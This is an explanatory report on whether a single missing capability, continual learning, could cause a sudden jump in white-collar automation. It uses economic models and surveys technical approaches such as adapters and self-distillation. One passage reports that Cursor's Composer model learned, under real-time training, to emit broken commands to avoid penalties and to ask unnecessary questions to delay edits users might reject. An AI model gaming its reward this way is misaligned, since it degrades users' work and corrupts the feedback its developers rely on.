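# Single gating capabilities, such as continual learning, as a cause of sudden automation

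## The claim that one missing ability holds back automation

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do many office tasks, yet people still hold most office jobs. One explanation is that AI lacks a single ability that a great many jobs require, called a gating capability, and cannot take over those jobs without it, however strong its other abilities are. If so, adding that ability could automate a large amount of work in a short time. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a widely read argument of this kind in June 2025, in which the missing ability was learning from experience and feedback.

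Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on his own experience using large language models, the systems behind chatbots. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small tools for his podcast that used the models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and draft essays with him a passage at a time. He scored the models "5/10" at these jobs, even though they are short, self-contained and in plain text, the kind of work language models should do best.

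Patel could have accepted that score from a new employee, because his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. A model did improve within a session, and after Patel had rewritten a few bad paragraphs himself, its next suggestions were often good. But the model lost that improvement when the session ended, so he kept hiring people. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone when each student must leave at the first mistake and the next, who has never held the instrument, gets only written notes, which he thinks could never be good enough.

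Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel that white-collar tasks would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could easily collect the necessary data. Patel disagreed. If progress stalled, he expected AI to do many separate tasks but eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment. He expected a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved continual learning. Copies of an AI system would then learn in workplaces across the economy and pool what they had learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people while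 it relies on notes to carry information between sessions.

Others in the field agree more about the diagnosis than about when the problem will be solved. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, begins by remarking that researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier than it looks, and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

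### Tasks, jobs and models

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a cleaned transcript or a paid invoice. A job is the bundle of tasks for which an employer holds one person responsible, including unusual cases that nobody wrote down. AI can therefore automate a large share of tasks without eliminating the jobs. If AI takes over 24 of a video editor's 40 weekly hours, the employer may want more videos or fewer editors, but still needs an editor. This is why Patel can expect AI to do many tasks while most of the employment survives.

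A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a remote employee's job without the employer having to reorganise the work around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). This standard is harder to meet than that of a useful tool, because a firm can reorganise its work around a tool's weaknesses.

A model doesn't improve in use because its weights, the numbers inside it that training sets, normally stay fixed after deployment, when the developer releases it. Before that, developers train the model on a very large body of data and then refine it in a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to post-training.

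During use, the model works from its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. It can adapt to that material without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. This explains why Patel's drafts got better late in a session. Some products extend a session by replacing older material with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

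Learning on the job and continual learning are different, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. In this report, learning on the job means getting better at a particular job by doing it and receiving feedback, which an employer could observe. Continual learning is the technical ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what came before. A system with fixed weights might learn on the job to some degree by using excellent notes. A model that updates its weights every night might be capable of continual learning and still be poor at learning one firm's habits.

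### Gating capabilities and blocked jobs

An ability is a gating capability if many jobs need it, AI lacks it, and AI cannot take over those jobs with its other abilities alone. The blocked jobs are those for which AI has every necessary ability except that one.

Many useful improvements fail this test. Faster output makes an AI cheaper to use in nearly every office, but a slower system could usually do the same jobs at a higher cost. Other abilities are essential to only a few occupations. An AI that cannot follow sign language cannot interpret for deaf clients, but fixing that would open up little work besides interpreting.

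The same ability can also be essential for automating one job but only helpful for automating another. Patel's editor has to learn a particular person's taste over months, while a clerk who applies a stable, written set of rules has much less to learn. The size of any jump in automation therefore depends on how many jobs are held back by the missing ability alone, and nobody can work that out just by studying the ability. Patel's 25% figure doesn't provide this number either. He forecasts that more than three quarters of white-collar employment would survive a stall in AI progress, but other things may also be holding back the automation of some of those jobs.

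### What counts as a jump

A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise far above what the earlier trend predicts. The usual measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's study of sudden progress in past technologies. It expresses the size of a jump in years of past progress gained at once:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

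In a worked example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the past rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Where growth is exponential, the comparison uses the growth rate. If a measure has doubled every year and then rises eightfold in one year, it has made three years' progress in one, a jump of two years.

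When progress is measured as a share of all work, the size of a jump in years depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. If AI went overnight from doing 10% of some kind of work to doing all of it, that would be a 45-year jump for a share that had been rising by two percentage points a year. For a share that had been doubling every year, it would be a jump of about 3.3 years, because getting from 10% to 100% takes about 3.3 doublings. A report of such a jump therefore needs to give the trend as well as the number of years.

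Two exclusions in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* are also relevant to AI. The group does not count progress that only catches up after a stall. If a model's usefulness at work stood still for four years and then returned to its old trend line, that would not count as a jump, even if it felt sudden. The group also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first unit is always an infinite increase. The share of paid work that machines do is therefore a better measure than the number of jobs that AI holds entirely on its own, which starts from zero.

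The choice of measure also matters. AI Impacts lists several measures for the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, including how much cotton it could process per minute in ideal conditions, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and how common the machines were. For AI, the corresponding measures are what a model can do, what it is worth to an employer once it is running, and how much work it has taken over.

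A system's capability, economic value and adoption can change separately. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, another AI Impacts page, gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island, when a small improvement makes them suddenly more useful. Value can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Daniel Miessler, a technology writer, argued in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that something close to a drop-in knowledge worker had arrived through the way Anthropic built its model into a product. Adoption can lag behind value, since a system can be worth a salary to thousands of firms that have not yet installed it.

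### The five premises

The argument that one missing ability could bring sudden automation rests on five premises:

1. Many jobs need the ability.
2. AI lacks it, and nothing substitutes for it.
3. Everything else those jobs need is in place.
4. The ability arrives over a short time.
5. Employers can use it quickly.

Patel's evidence for the first claim comes mostly from his own company, which is a small and unusual sample. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel does work few people can do, and that most white-collar hours are spent on far less bespoke work. Settling the question would require a count of jobs rather than more examples from podcasts.

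Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that nothing can substitute for the missing ability. If models stopped improving, he expects firms would build around what the models can already do, and he suggests giving a model a collection of Patel's past edits at the start of each session. People can also fill some gaps. AI Impacts notes that drivers already use computers to navigate, so navigation could improve before cars drove themselves. But people cannot fill every gap. If a computer reacts quickly but steers badly, a human driver cannot make use of its quick reactions. The more a workaround achieves, the more work AI takes over before it gains the missing ability, and the less work is left to be automated suddenly when it does.

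The claim requires every other necessary ability to be in place already. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thought that something other than learning on the job was the limit for most useful tasks. He wrote that in software engineering in mid-2025, models more often failed because they were poor at acting independently or got confused. Patel also names a second weakness, operating a computer through long errands. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. His dates put computer use first, which makes learning on the job the later constraint. But abilities remain uneven, and Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems in early 2026 still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

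Patel is closer to his critics on how fast continual learning will arrive than the phrase "huge discontinuity" suggests. He expects companies to release a "broken early version" well before a humanlike one, and in a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay he estimated that the human level would take another 5 to 10 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gives even odds that it will arrive by the end of 2028, but he also pictures a gradual change, with developers retraining models on workplace data every week and later every day. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds it easier to imagine a sudden "magic trick" that removes the limit.

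One economic argument for the gradual view, made by AI Impacts, is that developers spend more on reaching an advance that promises outsized gains, until the cost offsets much of the gain. Yet an ability's value can jump even if the ability improves gradually. An AI that learns a little may be no more employable than one that learns nothing. The argument for sudden automation therefore depends on how quickly the ability goes from too weak for the job to good enough.

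The last premise concerns employers. Patel denies that stodgy management is the reason large companies have not transformed their work with AI. A true drop-in worker by definition would not require a firm to reorganise, but the firm would still have to find out that the system works, trust it with its records and decide what to do with its current employees.

For one missing ability to cause a jump in the amount of work automated, all five premises must hold. A jump in the value of AI requires only the first four, because an employer's delay does not change what the system would be worth once installed. If employers are slow to adopt it, the value of AI can jump in a year while employment takes a decade to change. If the ability improves gradually through the range that matters, both value and the amount of work automated will rise steeply but continuously.

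## How one missing ability could turn steady progress into a jump

Suppose AI gets a little better at office work every year but still lacks one ability. Each year, that ability becomes the only missing requirement for a few more jobs. AI still can't take over those jobs, so the number of blocked jobs grows while the share of work that AI does barely changes. Once AI gains the missing ability, all of the blocked jobs can be automated at once.

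Let F(t) be the share of all jobs for which AI has everything it needs at time t, leaving the gating capability aside, and let s be the share of jobs that need the gating capability. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that jobs needing the capability are neither easier nor harder for AI in other respects. If the capability arrives at time T, then:

share of jobs automated before T = (1 − s) × F(t)

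share of jobs automated after T = F(t)

jump = s × F(T)

"Automated" here means that AI could do the job at a price an employer would pay, whether or not anyone has installed it yet. With s = 0.8 and F(T) = 0.6, 12% of jobs are automated the day before the capability arrives and 60% the day after, a jump of 48 percentage points. The values of s and F(T) are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one.

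The jump can happen without anything else speeding up. Suppose F had risen five points a year, from 20% to 60% over eight years. The automated share would have risen one point a year, from 4% to 12%, while the blocked share rose four points a year, from 16% to 48%. The jump from 12% to 60% would then equal 48 years of progress at one point a year, or just under 12 years on an exponential trend, since the automated share had tripled in eight years. Both figures exceed the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a moderate discontinuity.

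The capability's arrival multiplies the automated share by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is five here, whatever F is. The jump in percentage points does depend on F, and therefore on timing. If the capability had arrived eight years earlier, when F was 20%, it would have opened up only 16% of jobs. The longer it takes to arrive, the bigger the jump, provided AI keeps improving at everything else. Other things being equal, someone who expects continual learning in 2032 should therefore expect a bigger shock than someone who expects it next year. The automated share also grows faster afterwards, by five points a year instead of one, because every further rise in F now counts in full.

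### When the assumptions fail

Independence is the hardest assumption to check. The jobs AI already does all come from the 20% that don't need the capability, and AI can do 60% of those. Applying the same 60% to the other jobs is a guess, because AI does none of them yet. A job that requires months of learning a client's habits may also involve tense negotiations or legal responsibility. If AI were otherwise ready for only 30% of the jobs that need the capability, the jump would be 24 points, and the record before T would be the same.

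If a workaround such as good notes let AI take over a third of the blocked jobs early, AI would already do 28% of all jobs, and the jump would drop from 48 percentage points to 32.

The capability may also come gradually. Suppose jobs need different levels of it, from remembering a few workplace rules to learning a trade, and AI passes those levels evenly over eight years. The same 48 points then arrive at about 6 a year, which is six times the old pace, but no single year stands out. But the even spread is also a guess. If three quarters of the blocked jobs need roughly the same level, and steadily improving AI passes through that narrow range within a year, 36 of the 48 points arrive in that year.

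In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects continual learning to arrive gradually, comparing it with in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He predicts that he will then be saying AI also needs "X, Y, and Z".

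Other missing abilities can change the size of the jump considerably. Suppose a second ability is missing, and half of the otherwise ready jobs need it. F falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the gating capability takes AI from 6% of jobs to 30%, a jump of 24 points, and the second ability later adds another 30. If they arrive in the opposite order, the second ability adds only 6 points and the gating capability then adds 48. The total is 54 points in both cases, and the ability that arrives last adds more.

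With enough missing abilities, the jumps start to look like a trend. If AI lacks five abilities, each needed by half of all jobs independently of the others, and nothing else is in the way, it can do one job in 32. Each new ability doubles that share. If one arrived every two years, the share would double every two years for a decade. The last doubling, from half of all jobs to all of them, would fit the trend exactly but would be by far the largest change for workers.

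### Why value can leap when the weakest part improves

The calculation so far treats a job as all or nothing: AI either has every necessary ability or is no use. The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason in 1993 for thinking that much work is close to this. He named his O-ring production function after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In it, output is the product of the quality of each task:

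output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each task's quality, q, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and output is the product of these values. A job with nine tasks at 0.95 and one at 0.1 has an output of 0.063. Raising the weak task to 0.95 increases output to 0.60, nearly ten times as much. Perfecting the other nine tasks instead would increase it only to 0.1.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor's point that making one link in a chain more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. In the example, perfecting the nine good tasks adds 0.04 to output while the tenth is bad and 0.35 once it is good. This fits the complaint that models keep getting more impressive without getting much more useful, since developers may be improving the tasks that models already do well.

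However, Kremer's function does not produce a jump by itself. If the weak task improves by 0.1 every year, output rises by about 0.063 every year. A jump requires a cut-off. For example, an employer who won't accept output below 0.5 will want the system only once the weak task reaches about 0.79. The cut-off might come from the cost of checking and repairing the system's work, and it will differ between employers.

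The same function can also rise steeply through general improvement, with no single ability missing, because small errors compound across tasks. If all ten tasks stand at 0.7, output is 0.03. At 0.8 it is 0.11, at 0.9 it is 0.35 and at 0.95 it is 0.60. A sudden-looking rise in usefulness is therefore weak evidence that one particular ability had been limiting output.

Order also matters when two tasks are weak. With eight tasks at 0.95 and two at 0.1, output is 0.007. Fixing one weak task raises output to 0.063, and fixing the other raises it to 0.60. Each repair multiplies output by 9.5, but the second accounts for about 90% of the total gain, so a developer who supplied the first missing ability might conclude that it hadn't mattered.

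Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, covers speed instead of quality. If a person must still do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest k times as fast as a person would, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

When a person still has to do 10% of the work, an AI that is ten times as fast as the person speeds up the whole job 5.3 times. An AI that is a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times, and no AI can speed it up more than tenfold. If the hundred-times-faster AI does the person's 10% as well, the speedup for the whole job rises from 9.2 times to 100 times.

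Much of this jump would still happen if the person's share shrank gradually. If it fell by one percentage point a year, from 10% to zero, the speed-up would be about 17-fold after five years, 34-fold after eight, 50-fold after nine and 100-fold after ten. Almost three quarters of the gain would come in the last two years, even though the person's share fell at a constant rate.

### The last task in a job

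Economists have used the same mathematics to argue that automating part of a job can benefit the people who do it. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that remainder becomes a better job rather than just a smaller one.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Avi Goldfarb put a worker with a fixed amount of time into Kremer's function. Suppose the worker spreads 40 hours a week evenly over ten equally important tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If machines take over five of the tasks, the worker has eight hours instead of four for each of the rest and does them twice as well. Total output then rises as long as the machines achieve more than half the worker's earlier quality on the tasks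 they take over. Few real tasks improve in proportion to the hours spent on them, so in practice the machines would need to do better than that. Still, automation can make the worker more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise while automation is partial.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers the employer's return on automation. He supposes that automating any one task costs a firm $10 million in software, integration and training. If the people doing a job with 20 equal tasks cost the firm $5 million a year, automating the first task saves a twentieth of their time, worth $250,000 a year, and the firm needs 40 years to recover its investment. If the other 19 tasks are already automated and these people spend all their time on the last one, automating it saves the full $5 million a year, and the firm recovers its investment in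 two years.

A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that automation of such jobs would show "extreme abruptness", because firms would wait until outside developers had dealt with 19 of the tasks and then replace the job overnight. Gans and Goldfarb support a milder version. In their model, firms make discrete decisions and may need to adopt several tools as a bundle, even when the quality of the machines improves smoothly. But firms differ in their wage bills and switching costs, so each can act abruptly without all of them acting in the same year.

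Jobs also differ in how many essential tasks they contain. Imas contrasts a management consultant, whose work has at least seven or eight distinct parts, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. One new ability could be enough to automate the driver's job, while the consultant's might survive several breakthroughs. Patel has in mind broad office jobs like the consultant's, and for them F, the share for which everything else is in place, could easily be low.

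Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* notes that in 2013 researchers gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth through 2034, compared with a 6% fall for bookkeeping and auditing clerks. The clerks record and reconcile transactions, while accountants also interpret tax law for a particular client and carry legal liability for what they sign. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports firm-level research consistent with this, in which higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for labour but exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it.

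On the O-ring account, accountants should prosper as long as AI can't do some part of their job, even in the year before it masters the last part. Healthy employment now is therefore consistent with either decades of partial automation or sudden full automation.

### When cheaper AI changes who does the work

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed model of how smooth progress turns into abrupt reorganisation. It describes production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the end. A chain needs less checking, but it succeeds only if every step does, and after a failure the worker has to run the whole chain again.

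One of their examples has two steps: a short one that needs a highly skilled worker and is hard for AI, and a long one that needs less skill and is easy for AI. AI quality, α, is the probability that AI succeeds at a step of standard difficulty. When α is below 0.25, the firm does best with two specialists and no AI, at a cost of 18 units. Between 0.25 and 0.77, AI helps with the easy step, and the cost falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it is cheaper for AI to do both steps as a chain and for a single, less skilled worker to check the result. The cost then falls steeply, to about 4 when α is 0.9 and 2 when α is 1.

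At 0.77 the two arrangements cost the same, so the firm's costs start to fall faster there but don't jump. The firm gains almost nothing on the day it reorganises, but a great deal as progress continues. The skilled specialist's job, however, disappears all at once at that point, even though price data would show steep but continuous improvement.

The example generously assumes that the less skilled worker can spot each failure and try again. At a quality of 0.77, the chain works only about one time in six, so it is worth using only if the worker can do this. If judging the hard step takes the same expertise as doing it, the specialist is needed for longer.

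Demirer and colleagues also show why an ability matters more when a job needs it repeatedly. In another of their examples, each step takes five units of time by hand, or one unit to supervise if AI does it. AI always succeeds at odd-numbered steps but only one time in ten at even-numbered ones. A ten-step job then takes 30 units, because a person has to do the even-numbered steps by hand. If a single missing ability explains all the failures and AI acquires it, the ten steps become one chain with one check at the end. The job then takes 1 unit, whereas counting the steps separately would have predicted 10.

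Current AI use offers some evidence for this mechanism. Demirer and colleagues combined a standard American list of occupational tasks with ratings of which tasks suit AI and records of how people use Anthropic's models. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suitable steps, AI did noticeably fewer of those steps when they were scattered through the workflow. The measure of scatter is rough because a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The finding shows that interruptions between AI-suitable steps matter, but it doesn't show whether the same ability is missing at each interruption.

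Even if each firm is rigid, many firms that differ in how well they can use the same AI can add up to a smooth relationship between labour and output for the whole economy. Sharp thresholds inside firms therefore don't guarantee a jump in national statistics. Many firms would have to cross their thresholds at about the same time, which might happen if the lack of the same ability had been holding them all back.

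### Many weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weak-link reasoning to economic growth and come out far from a sudden transformation. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by:

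(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They try this on software, about 2% of American GDP, and on all cognitive work, which they put at a third. The resulting gains in GDP vary a lot with σ:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 14% | 50% | 238% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in everything a remote worker does would raise GDP by only about 18%. They support a low σ by pointing out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Most studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour also find values below one, though some recent estimates are as high as 0.7, and the right-hand columns of the table show how much the result depends on this value. The calculation also holds the output of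 all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything that displaced office workers might produce in other jobs.

A gain of only 18% in GDP is compatible with a huge jump in automation, since machines do all the country's cognitive work in this scenario. The figure measures the change in output, so we can infer little from it about how many people would keep their jobs.

Under the same formula, with σ at 0.3, if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would multiply by about 3.6 and stop there, because people would still be doing the other 5%. If machines took over that 5% as well, the ceiling would disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, "which delays the large gains".

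The length of the delay depends on which past rate of improvement continues. If machines improve across the economy as they have in private business generally, Jones and Tonetti find that incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

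Jones and Tonetti's calibration is fragile because it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each industry's work machines took over in past decades. Those estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

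One result in the paper supports the case for a jump. When automation proceeds smoothly, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when their costs are equal, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving. When automation isn't smooth, productivity jumps at the switch.

A gating capability can make automation abrupt. Suppose an employee costs $80,000 a year, and the cost of having AI do the same work halves every year. If AI has every ability the job requires, the firm switches when AI also costs $80,000 a year. It saves nothing at first, and a year later it is saving $40,000 annually. If a missing ability delays the switch by three years, the cost of AI will have fallen to $10,000, and the firm will save $70,000 annually as soon as it switches. The potential savings from blocked jobs therefore grow even if the number of blocked jobs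 stays the same.

### Systems that firms have no time to install

In the cases so far, potential builds up because AI cannot yet do the jobs. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes how potential can also build up when AI can do useful work, because companies are slow to adopt it.

He expected developers to remove the basic limitations that kept capable models from acting as workers, such as their inability to spend weeks on a project or use a computer as a person does. The end result would be a drop-in remote worker. Earlier systems would need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious changes to workflows and infrastructure, before a company got much value from them. He thought it plausible that this work would take longer than removing the limitations, so companies would still be underusing the earlier systems when the drop-in worker arrived. The jump in economic value "could be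 somewhat discontinuous", an effect he likened to a sonic boom.

In Aschenbrenner's account, companies skip the weaker systems because they run out of time to adopt them, not because they decide to wait. Deliberate waiting would make the effect stronger, and it is plausible. A manager facing a three-year integration project has little reason to start if a system that needs no integration is two years away. But managers would have to believe that forecast, and those used to software sales pitches may well doubt it.

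In the earlier example, AI could do 12% of jobs just before the gating capability arrived. If companies had installed AI in only a quarter of those, it would be doing 3% of jobs. A true drop-in worker would raise the share of jobs AI could do to 60%, which is 57 points above actual use. Of those points, 48 come from jobs that had been blocked and 9 from jobs that AI could already do but companies hadn't yet automated.

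Those 9 points would be a sudden increase in how much work AI does, with no change in its capabilities. The increase would be smaller if intermediate systems became good at the tedious work of connecting databases and rewriting procedures, because companies could then install each generation before the next one arrived.

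## Learning on the job and the methods that might provide it

The calculations so far give the gating capability an arrival date but don't cover how anyone would build it. For learning on the job, the ability Patel has in mind, we can describe fairly exactly what current systems lack.

A released model's weights stay fixed, so only notes written by a person or the model remain after a session ends. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) says the model has to "re-learn" from its prompt every time. Chatbots that seem to remember their users are reading such notes. Transformer explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, keeps chat information in a separate database and looks it up much as it would look up a web page.

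Developers have reasons not to update a model's weights even when they could. If every user's feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that the results of safety tests done before release may not hold for a model that keeps learning afterwards. But the main technical obstacle is that learning new things tends to damage what a model has already learned.

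### Why new learning overwrites old

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the current examples. A network doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each thing it can do, so a step that helps with one task can change numbers that another task relies on. A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose task A is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and training has set w₁ and w₂ to 1. Task B is to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on task B alone raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the answer when x₂ is 0. The model now gets task B right but answers 4 on task A. Training didn't prevent this error because the data no longer contained an example of task A.

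The model could have learned both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 gets both right. Training on a mixture of the two finds those values, because whenever a step makes the model worse at task A, the next example of task A moves the weights back. Researchers call the sudden loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and mixing old data with new is the standard way to avoid it.

Mixing old data with new takes a lot of computation. Meta's language model Llama 3 70B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. If Meta added a million tokens of workplace experience by retraining on everything, it would have to process about 15 million old tokens for each new one. Developers can instead replay a sample of the old data, which takes far less computation, but the model is then more likely to forget whatever the sample leaves out.

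Forgetting may also be less of a problem in large models. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, notes that developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights. The two tasks above interfere because both use w₁, and this kind of overlap is less common in a model with more weights. However, Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Lampinen thinks the harder problem now is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models don't reliably benefit this way from the huge number of tasks they have already learned.

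### Changing only part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might train a table B with 4,096 rows and 32 columns and a table A with 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and then use:

new weights = W + B × A

The two thin tables together contain about 262,000 numbers, less than 2% of the 16.8 million in W. Transformer compares the result to sticky notes in a cookbook, and says each of these additions, called adapters, takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. A developer could therefore keep one for every customer, and can always restore the original model by removing the adapter. Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way.

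An adapter's small size limits how much it can change a model, and LoRA doesn't specify what the adapter should learn from a day's work. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a model's own attempts at a series of related tasks. The best combination did only slightly better than keeping past attempts in the context.

Google has tried changing the design of the model itself. Its Titans design, published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The small network updates its weights during use whenever it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a model layers that update at different speeds, so that the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier.

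HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, outperformed standard language models on several benchmarks. Its versions ranged from 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to an estimate cited in Transformer. HOPE was better at retaining information in Google's tests, but they did not measure whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said HOPE might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that".

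### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has been selling a model that learns from use. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject and releases new versions throughout the day. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* puts each cycle, from collecting data to releasing a new model, at one and a half to two hours.

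The training also teaches Tab when to show nothing. For example, if an accepted suggestion earned three points and a rejected one lost one, a suggestion would be worth showing only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

*Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. A new version can be ready in about five hours. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to sometimes produce broken commands to avoid a penalty, or ask unnecessary questions to delay edits that users might reject.

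Cursor's models get far more data about a single question than an AI learning one person's job would. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, and all of them provide evidence about which edits programmers accept. Patel argues that successful products of this kind have all had to learn one thing from millions of users, whereas an employee has to learn how one organisation works. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a similar objection to monthly retraining on successful programming sessions. The new model would be a better programmer in general, but it would not remember the state of anybody's project.

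### Training a model to imitate itself after a long session

Patel sees more promise in on-policy self-distillation. In his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he proposes using it to move what a model has learned in a session into its weights.

The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher has the whole session in its context, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and the training software compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each token of it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself, rather than on answers from someone else. In the basic version, training minimises:

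loss = average over the student's answers of the sum, over all tokens, of log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose a video editor explained during the session that her clips never open with a question. The student might give a 30% probability to a word that begins a question, and the teacher only 3%. If the student writes that word, it adds log(10), or about 2.3, to the loss, and training makes the word less likely. Where the two already agree, training changes little, which is one reason to hope that older abilities will survive.

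Patel argues that the method needs only a model that learns the right things within a session, not an automatic check on whether the work was good. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score for hours of work. Training the model to reproduce the session's transcript would be a poor substitute, because people don't get better at their jobs by memorising everything that happened each day.

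Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version in which the teacher sees an expert's example answer. They used Wikipedia articles containing about 200,000 tokens to teach a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. They then asked it direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

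| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
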